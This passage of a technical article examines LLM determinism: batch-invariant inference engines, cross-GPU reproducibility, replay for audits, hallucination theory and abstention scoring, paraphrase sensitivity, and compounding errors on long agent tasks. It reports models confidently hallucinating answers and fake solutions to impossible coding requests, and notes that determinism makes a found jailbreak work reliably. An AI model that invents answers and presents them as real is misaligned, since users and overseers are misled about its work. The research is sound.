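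The figures for vLLM and SGLang are for one popular set of attention kernels, and a second set also failed in every category. One cause is that some of Gemma's layers look back only over a limited stretch of text. The attention software checks the longest text in the batch to decide whether it needs to enforce this limit, and that decision changes how it divides up the work. A long text can therefore change the scores of other texts in the same batch. Qin and colleagues note that such mismatches are not necessarily bugs, since the developers may have promised less than the new definition requires.

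A setting called "deterministic" can fail to make answers repeatable in other ways. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode repeated seeded random answers only if every request in the batch was sampled in the same way. The answers changed in all 20 tests in which one other request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p. According to vLLM's *batch invariance* guide for Huawei's Ascend chips, three common scheduling features are incompatible with its batch-invariant mode, and the software does not switch them off automatically.

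Vosti, the engine that Qin and colleagues built to meet their definition, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. They also proved that it meets the definition, using programs that check each step of the proof. One half of the proof, on scheduling and stored results, shows that if every stored result depends only on the text it belongs to before a step, the same is true after the step. The other half, on the kernels, shows that a request's numbers go through the same operations in the same order whether it runs alone or with many others. The first half takes about 65,000 lines of proof for 14,000 lines of program.

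Qin and colleagues still assume in this proof that the GPU and the compiler, which translates the kernels into machine instructions, work as expected. They also assume that certain stored numbers never overflow to infinity, which the engine does not check while running. Vosti works on only one GPU at a time. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes and the standard modes of both engines.

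### What the guarantees leave out

All these guarantees hold only for one fixed configuration. CoRun's, for example, does not cover changes to the GPU type, the kernel version, the number format or how the model is split across GPUs.

Hardware matters because each generation of Nvidia GPUs has its own circuits for matrix multiplication, and these round in ways that Nvidia does not document. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, instead use simpler circuits that follow a public standard. They also make the order of the additions depend only on the size of the matrices. In seven test multiplications, three generations of GPU gave bit-for-bit identical results. An earlier method, which uses 32-bit arithmetic but leaves the order to Nvidia's software, did not match across all three generations in any of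 the seven tests. The new method covers only the network's large matrix multiplications. Attention and normalisation still run on other code, whose results could differ between GPUs.

Software updates have similar effects. Cankaya found that a major update to Nvidia's libraries changed the numbers inside the network by 1% to 5%, while a minor one changed nothing. A hospital that relied on exact repetition would have to freeze its hardware and software, or accept that answers might change with each upgrade.

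The input can also change without anyone noticing. The standard template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date into the model's hidden instructions. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests that continued past midnight, up to 37.6% of the prompts produced different answers on different GPUs, but none would have if the date had been fixed. A guarantee of determinism would not have helped, because the input text was different.

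The guarantee doesn't cover correctness either. Qin and colleagues give the example of an engine that assigns every token a score of zero and always outputs the first token in its vocabulary, which would be deterministic but useless. Their proof shows that Vosti always computes the same thing, but not that it computes what the model's designers intended.

### What exact repetition is good for

Determinism is most clearly useful to the people who build these systems. In regression testing, software teams rerun a fixed set of tests after every change. If 33 answers differ from the day before, a team using a standard engine can't tell whether its change or the server load is responsible. With a deterministic engine on the same hardware, the team can rule out the load. The same holds for agents. Qi and colleagues found that a different batch changed the command a model sent to a tool for 2 of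 188 queries.

A second use is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Usually one piece of software generates the answers and another trains the model. The training software recomputes the probability of each token and, because of rounding, gets slightly different values, so the model trains on answers that were generated with slightly different probabilities from those used in training. In one experiment by Xin and colleagues, only 1.0% to 47.7% of the recomputed probabilities exactly matched the originals.

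Such small differences can ruin a training run. In a test designed to provoke the problem, a small model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 29.2% to 8.5% during training with standard software. With Detent, the probabilities matched exactly and training remained stable. Thinking Machines saw a similar collapse and found that either matching the probabilities exactly or applying a standard statistical correction for the mismatch prevented it.

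In high-stakes uses, exact replay is mainly useful for audits and for investigating incidents. Cooper and colleagues write that finance, healthcare and law must be able to replay a model's exact response. An ordinary log already shows what the model answered, but replaying the request can confirm that the log is genuine and that the stated model produced the answer. An investigator can also change one detail of the prompt, see whether the outcome changes, and rule out chance as the cause. To replay an agent's run, the investigator also needs a record of everything its tools returned, because a website or database may have changed since.

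Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, shows that recording the conditions and recreating them later is enough for such replays, even if the service is not deterministic. Most of the conditions are fixed in advance: the GPU type, the software versions, the number format and the number of GPUs sharing the model. The batch size changes as the server runs, but recording it adds only one whole number per step to the log. With all of these held constant, standard software gave identical bits each time. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, so an auditor may not need the same hardware.

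That work is meant to let countries check each other's compliance with agreements to limit AI. If a data centre secretly ran extra work in the same batch, the rounding could reveal it. Cankaya found one exception to exact replay, in some models whose numbers had been compressed to save memory, because their kernel added partial sums in whatever order the GPU's threads finished. Yuan and colleagues gave this explanation for varying answers, and Thinking Machines disputed it. In Cankaya's tests, it applied only to this kind of kernel.

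Customers of a hosted model cannot run such a replay themselves. Only the company knows the batch sizes, and for most leading models only the company has the weights, the numbers the network learned in training.

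## Errors that remain when every run is identical

A deterministic LLM gives exactly one output for each input. That output can still be false, and two phrasings of the same question can produce different outputs. When the model is wrong, it is wrong for everyone who sends the same text.

### Facts that appear only once

In May 2025, the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the computer scientist Adam Kalai's birthday and gave three different dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, although the prompt had asked for a date only if the model knew it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) traces such errors to the way companies train and grade their models. A deterministic version might have repeated one of the three dates every time. It would have been no more accurate, and users would not have seen the conflicting dates, which were the clearest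 sign that the model was guessing.

The errors begin in pretraining, when a network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which companies then turn into an assistant through post-training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a calibrated base model will make things up even if its training text contains no errors. A model is calibrated in this sense if it produces a piece of information about as often as real text does. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday.

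Real text regularly contains facts that the training text lacked. A calibrated model must therefore assign some probability to statements that were not in its training text. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability falls on false statements.

An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing shows how much probability this is. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and five of them are the only one of their species in the notebook. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 5%. Facts work the same way:

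hallucination rate ≥ (facts seen exactly once ÷ n) − miscalibration − small corrections

where n is the number of training documents, each of which states at most one fact. If half of all posts about lunches are the only record of that lunch, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes.

The bound does not explain every hallucination. Titles of research articles usually appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent them. They also see none for arithmetic errors, because arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. *Innovation* (2026) points out another limit, which is that the framework defines a fact as whatever the source of the documents contains. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia lacks.

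### From judging statements to making them

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to prompts and to models that can reply "I don't know". They did so by linking generation to an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half of the statements come from error-free text and the other half are random errors. The base model serves as the judge: it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then, for any model,

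err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_judge is the share of test statements it misjudges, and |V| is the number of possible valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model generates statements it would accept and how often such statements occur in real text.

The proof is short:

1. The judge can reject valid statements or accept errors. Each kind of statement makes up half of the test, so 2 × err_judge equals the share of real text that the judge rejects plus the share of possible errors that it accepts.
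2. The model generates every accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|. The share of errors it accepts is therefore no larger than its probability of generating one of them.
3. The model generates rejected statements about as often as they occur in real text, give or take δ. Some of these are errors. The rest are valid statements with a probability of at most 1/|E| each, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|.
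4. Adding these limits together gives the bound.

Each person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid replies to errors, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5%. A perfectly calibrated model that misjudged 10% of birthday statements would generate errors at least 19% of the time. For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues reproduce the earlier result that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They also describe an algorithm that comes very close to this rate, so nobody could prove a much higher bound for calibrated models in general.

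These theorems apply to answers sampled from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding puts all the probability on one answer, which makes the system badly calibrated, and the theorems then give no useful bound. But the birthday is still missing from the training data, so a greedy system that names a date will be right about once in 365 times. Greedy decoding avoids this error only when "I don't know" is the most probable reply.

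Other errors arise because the model is too simple for the task. A trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from the previous two, must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with the same probabilities for "her mind" and "his mind". It therefore errs at least half the time, whether or not it picks words at random. DeepSeek-V3 had a similar difficulty in counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", because the word reaches the network as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, correctly answered 1 by spelling the word out letter by letter, a method that repeating V3's computation exactly would not have supplied.

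### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Post-training can teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but most benchmarks discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Under such grading, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

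*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answers almost every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower. A company that chose between them by accuracy would therefore pick o4-mini, the model that makes far more errors.

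The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore pays only if p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score for an answer at three levels of confidence:

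| Threshold t | Cost of an error | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The right threshold depends on the use. A wrong guess about what an abbreviation stands for does little harm, while a wrong load limit for a lift could kill someone. The rule therefore has to be in the prompt, because a model otherwise has no basis for setting the threshold.

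The 2026 paper tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below the zero that a program would get by always replying "I don't know".

The researchers also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lost some correct answers, so ordinary accuracy fell. When the prompt included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. The safeguard works only if the two answers can differ. Under exact greedy decoding they would always agree, so every hallucination would pass the check.

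### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their theorem as proof that hallucinations are inevitable, a claim headlines often make, because post-training can reduce hallucinations while making the model less calibrated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes the simpler point that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. A program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else.

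*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that abstention can withhold information the model has. Its example is a question about recent diplomatic negotiations. A model could reply with an invented agreement that cuts tariffs by 15%, or it could express uncertainty about every aspect of the talks, including those it has facts about. The paper counts both replies as failures of truthfulness.

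In high-stakes work, hallucinating is usually worse than abstaining. A clinician who reads "I don't know" can look the answer up, but may act on an invented dose without noticing anything wrong. A system can avoid hallucination by abstaining on every input, but one that abstains too often is useless. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore focuses on coverage, meaning how many inputs a system can answer correctly without ever hallucinating. Whether hallucination is inevitable is the wrong thing to argue about for a system with a narrow task, though it remains a fair worry about one that has to answer anything.

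Abstention also requires a model to recognise what it cannot do. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models on 270 impossible programming requests. On average, the models hallucinated a solution 54% of the time and refused 31%. On solvable requests, they wrongly refused only once in 1,547 attempts. They could have refused far more of the impossible requests, but they failed to recognise them as impossible.

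### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that the company Artificial Analysis uses to measure guessing. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct. This measures how often a model guesses wrong when it should have abstained, not how often it is wrong overall.

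The rates vary widely between models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. By December, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, came next at 8%, so a model evidently does not need to know much to abstain well.

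Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the overall ranking. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It was wrong on about 12% and gave no full answer to the remaining 9%, so its hallucination rate was roughly 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

The net score corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, which is more appropriate for a quiz than for hospital use. With a penalty of 9 per error, the same answers from Claude Fable 5.2 would score about −29, which is worse than if it had answered nothing. The model might abstain more if the prompt stated that penalty, but the four models in the SimpleQA test did not abstain enough.

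Progress has still been fast. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that when the benchmark came out, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise to 67 understates the improvement. None of this improvement required determinism. The gap between 4% and 59% reflects how models behave when they lack a fact, and a company's model could have either rate with or without random draws.

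### The same question in other words

An LLM receives "Can I claim this laptop as an expense?" and "Is this laptop tax-deductible?" as different sequences of tokens. Pretraining makes the model better at predicting text but does not force it to give the same scores to two phrasings with the same meaning.

Greedy decoding can turn a small difference in scores into opposite answers. Suppose a question is phrased in two ways, and "Yes" and "No" are the only likely replies. "Yes" scores 0.2 higher than "No" for the first phrasing and 0.2 lower for the second. Softmax then gives "Yes" a probability of 55% for the first and 45% for the second. Both are close to even, but a greedy system answers "Yes" to everyone who uses the first phrasing and "No" to everyone who uses the second. A sampling system would give both groups a mixture of answers, so anyone who asked twice would have a fair chance of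 noticing the uncertainty. With greedy decoding, a user would have to think of rewording the question to notice it.

Models also make errors because they have learned shortcuts. Joshi and colleagues recall that models reached human scores on GLUE, a set of language tests, within about two years. Later studies found that many of these models relied on superficial cues. In one GLUE task, a model must judge whether two questions mean the same thing. It can do well by checking whether they share many words, but a model that does this fails when someone rewrites one of the questions with synonyms.

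Joshi and colleagues measured how rewording questions affects accuracy in 17 models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. They made three altered versions of each of four GLUE tasks: paraphrases, small changes such as synonyms or a different tense, and rewrites designed to confuse. They divided the average accuracy on the altered versions by the accuracy on the original. With greedy decoding, this ratio was between 0.72 and 0.87. A model that got 90% of the original questions right and had a ratio of 0.8 would average 72% on the altered ones, so on average at least 18 answers in every 100 would change from right to wrong.

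Some of the loss may come from flawed rewrites, since a language model wrote some of them and the filters that checked their meaning are imperfect. The models are also old, but researchers have measured the same weakness in newer agent systems.

### One error for every user

Suppose 10,000 people send a model the same question. A model that errs at random 1% of the time gives about 100 of them a wrong answer, while a deterministic model gives a wrong answer to all of them or none. If 1% of questions have a wrong fixed answer, the deterministic model makes the same average number of errors per question, but its errors are concentrated in those questions. If it gets a drug dose wrong, every clinic that sends the same text receives the same wrong dose.

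When every run is identical, repeating a question doesn't help catch an error, because the model gives the same answer. Asking a colleague who uses the same model doesn't help either. Insurers and regulators also have reason to prefer scattered failures, since a hundred isolated mistakes are easier to absorb than 10,000 simultaneous ones.

An error that repeats on every run is easier to study and correct. An engineer can reproduce it from a single report, just as a single division could show whether a Pentium had the division bug. Determinism also helps attackers. Joshi and colleagues note that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety training, works reliably on a deterministic model once someone has found it. Whether determinism makes a service safer in this respect depends on whether the company or attackers find the errors first.

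### The case against a single answer

Joshi and colleagues go further and claim that determinism damages LLMs and the tests of them. Their paper, from January 2026, distinguishes three levels of stability:

- **Bitwise determinism** is the strictest.
- **Distributional reproducibility** means that single answers may vary, but their frequencies stay the same whatever the seed, hardware or server load. A model that says "Yes" 55% of the time today will do so next week.
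- **Semantic stability** is consistency in meaning or outcome, whatever the wording.

One proposal is for engineers to aim for stable frequencies and stable meaning, and to keep bitwise determinism for debugging, regression tests and some kinds of training. The distinction is useful because a stable diagnosis matters more to a hospital than identical sentences. But a model with reproducible frequencies can still be wrong 45% of the time.

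Four sets of experiments are meant to show the damage from greedy decoding. In the GLUE tests, the team compared a single greedy answer with the most common of ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7. When the questions were reworded, GPT-4o kept 87% to 93% of its accuracy with sampling and 75% to 84% with greedy decoding. A few results went the other way. For example, Vicuna-7B, a small open model, was better at judging whether a text was positive or negative with greedy decoding.

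The next experiments used newer material that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. After reading a few examples, the models had to detect sentiment or sarcasm in reviews and Reddit comments. For most models, one greedy answer was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a vote among 16 samples. In a summarisation task with detailed instructions on length, content and style, Mixtral-8×22B met all the requirements 49% of the time with greedy decoding and 68% of the time when a program picked the best of eight samples. For the much smaller Phi-2, the figure rose only from 30% to 35%.

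Joshi and colleagues sampled up to 32 solutions to each of 3,000 reasoning problems. Models usually produced several distinct lines of reasoning, and for many problems that greedy decoding got wrong, at least one sample was right. They call these cases "collapsed failures" because the model could produce the right answer but greedy decoding did not.

All these comparisons are between one greedy answer and many sampled ones, so they mix the effect of randomness with the effect of extra attempts. Comparing one greedy answer with one sampled answer would be a fair test of randomness. Other researchers made a similar comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found no change in accuracy.

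Another problem with the summarisation result is that the program picked the best of eight summaries using the same scores that then decided whether the summary was a success. One of those scores relied on a human-written reference summary, which a real user would not have. Requiring only one correct sample is also a generous standard. On yes-or-no questions, which made up a third of the reasoning problems, eight random guesses would include the right answer 99.6% of the time. The number of successes therefore depends on how strictly the researchers judged the reasoning behind each answer.

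The paper's exact numbers deserve little weight. One figure is still labelled "placeholder", and the paper reports results for a LLaMA-3 model with 7 billion parameters, a size Meta never released. It also gives the largest gains in the summarisation task as 10 to 13 points in one place and up to 19 points in another. But its general finding that several attempts beat one is well supported elsewhere.

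The fourth claim, that single-answer tests hide rare dangerous outputs, matters most for high-stakes use. The arithmetic supports Joshi and colleagues if the public gets a version of the model that samples its replies. Suppose a prompt leads to a harmful reply once in 1,000 draws. A greedy test will almost certainly miss it. Testers would have about a 10% chance of seeing it in 100 samples, and would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance.

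If the deployed system is also greedy, however, nobody who sends that exact prompt will get the harmful reply, so the greedy test gave the right result for that prompt. The harmful reply may still be the most probable one for other phrasings. Testers therefore need to vary the prompts whether or not the deployed system samples, but they need many samples per prompt only if it does.

More fundamentally, Joshi and colleagues wrongly treat determinism and greedy decoding as the same thing. Their definition of bitwise determinism rules out sampling, but with fixed seeds, a system such as CoRun can repeat sampled answers exactly. A tester could run a prompt with seeds 1 to 3,000 on such a system and see how widely the replies vary. If seed 812 produced a dangerous reply, an engineer could replay that run, change the model or its safeguards, and try the same seed again. The voting experiments would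 work just as well with 16 fixed seeds, and would give the same result every time.

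## How errors add up over long tasks, and how voting reduces them

An agent that repairs a program or processes an insurance claim works through many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. Suppose that each of n steps succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then has to get every step right, so the probabilities multiply:

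P(success) = p × p × … × p = p^n

For independent attempts at one task, pass^k follows the same formula. The table shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The 37% figure recurs because an agent that averages one mistake per task completes about 37% of long tasks without a mistake, however long they are.

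*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to a chosen level s. The answer is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the chance of getting each step right. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of finishing about 693. The second agent can handle tasks ten times as long, though it would score less than one percentage point higher on an ordinary benchmark.

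Errors add up the same way when an agent is deterministic. If it gets 1% of steps wrong, and those steps are scattered without pattern among its tasks, it also completes about 37% of its 100-step tasks, and it completes the same ones every time it runs.

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, used this formula in a 2023 debate at New York University to argue against LLMs, which are autoregressive, meaning that they generate each token from the tokens before it. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reproduces his argument. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. In a thread that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reposts, LeCun adds that training can make e smaller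 but never remove the problem, and that a solution would require models that are not autoregressive.

Taken literally, the formula predicts far more failures than we observe. If e were one in a thousand, a 10,000-token answer would almost never be correct, but reasoning models often write that much and still solve competition problems. Either e is much smaller than that for these models, or most of their errors don't make the final answer wrong.

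LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts. But the argument has a weaker point. Even without independence, the probability of a correct answer is

(1 − e_1) × (1 − e_2) × … × (1 − e_n)

where e_i is the chance of leaving the set of correct answers at token i, given that the text has stayed inside it so far. This product shrinks exponentially only if the risks stay above some fixed level, and many tokens carry almost no risk, such as the end of a long word or a closing bracket. If a 10,000-token answer depends on five real decisions with a 1% risk each, it comes out right 95% of the time.

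Models also correct themselves. A commenter in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model can write down a wrong result and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. LeCun's e must therefore count only mistakes that the later text does not correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but doubts that the assumption of constant, unrecoverable errors holds for systems that check their work.

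As a rough calculation, suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong, and tests catch 95% of those errors and make it try again. About one step in 2,000 then stays wrong. This repair raises the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 95%, and over 1,000 steps from almost nothing to about 60%, but over 10,000 steps the rate is still below 1%. Imperfect repair only slows the decline, so LeCun is right that a long enough task will almost certainly fail if some fixed risk remains at every step. How soon that happens has to be measured. In an April 2026 talk reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun still treated the LLM approach as essentially a dead end.

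### What happens on long tasks

The best-known measurements come from METR, a US non-profit that tests AI systems. It pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate against the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve predicts a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%. Both horizons measure the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent runs.

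Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that something very like p^n explains these data. He treats each minute of human work as a step and assumes the agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute it reaches. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon, h, is the agent's half-life. The agent completes a task of t minutes with probability 0.5^(t/h). This probability is 80% when t is about 0.32 × h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

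METR's figures for two OpenAI models, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, allow a check:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard were constant | 80% horizon in METR's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

Both models fail on short tasks more often than a constant hazard implies. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes a later analysis in which Ord drops the assumption of a constant hazard and concludes that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on.

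Zhao, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, shows that METR's curves cannot establish this either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and that an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance for a hard one. It would complete 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. The risk of failure would seem to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, even though it stays constant within each task.

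METR's results contain such a mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, it would have succeeded in all six on only about 1.6% of the tasks. Much of the apparent randomness in a 50% success rate is therefore a stable difference between tasks GPT-5 can do and tasks it can't. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of difficulty, since going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

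Zhao also tested an assumption behind p^n, that the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the steps both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seem to explain much of the loss.

Time horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lower end is more than twice the horizon GPT-5 had six months earlier. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It had human completion times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). ErnestScribbler (2026),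 in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would barely affect their doubling time.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included far longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports continued exponential progress on some capabilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

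This growth weakens the claim that compounding errors doom LLMs, but a 50% horizon is of little use to a hospital. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. If a model's risk of failing were constant throughout a task, its 99% horizon would be about 1/69 of its 50% horizon, or roughly 10 minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The 80% figures for o3 and GPT-5 suggest that the actual 99% horizon would be even shorter.

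### Mistakes that breed mistakes

METR's tasks mix planning, knowledge and execution. Sinha and colleagues isolated execution with a simple task. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so a constant p cannot describe it. The trends were the same at different temperatures.

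To find out why, the team rewrote the model's record of its earlier answers. With an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, a known effect of long inputs. The more wrong answers the team inserted, the further accuracy fell. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. The model has learned to continue a text the way it began, so mistakes in the text make further mistakes more likely. Larger models handled long inputs better, but not records full of errors. LeCun's critics are therefore right that the errors in these models are not independent, but the dependence makes results worse than p^n implies.

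The effect disappeared in reasoning models. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Removing old turns from the input helped other models, but this works only if the task doesn't need those turns. Asking models to recheck their totals each turn gave mixed results, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking.

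Reasoning also let models do many more steps in one go. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not add up more than six numbers from the dictionary with 80% accuracy. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. But that was a 2025 model on an artificial task, on which a pocket calculator would have made no errors, and real work can go wrong in many more ways.

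### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers faced compounding errors long before LLMs. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann proved that a machine can compute as reliably as desired even if every component sometimes fails at random. His design replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that carry the same signal, and adds components that take a majority vote among the wires at every stage, before errors can accumulate. It works only if the components fail independently and their error rate is below a certain threshold.

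The benefit of a vote is easy to calculate. Suppose five voters answer a yes-or-no question, each independently right 90% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.9^3 × 0.1^2 + 5 × 0.9^4 × 0.1 + 0.9^5 = 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 = 99.1%

The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which voters are right. The result depends heavily on how good the voters are:

| Each voter is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 15 is right |
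|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | 99.997% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |

Voting gives a more accurate answer than a single voter when the voters are usually right, and a less accurate one when they are usually wrong. With more than two possible answers, though, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, as long as no wrong answer gets more.

Over long tasks, voting on each step works better than voting on complete attempts. An agent that gets 90% of steps right almost never completes 100 steps without an error, so five complete attempts will nearly always all be wrong. If five votes decide each step instead, the agent succeeds 42% of the time, and with 15 votes per step it succeeds 99.7% of the time.

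### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Leading models that tried to write out a whole solution had failed with more than five or six disks.

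The team's system, MAKER, makes a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, for every move. Each call receives the rules, a known strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the new position. Calls don't include the rest of the history, so earlier confusion cannot spread through it. MAKER discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format, because such responses often come from muddled reasoning.

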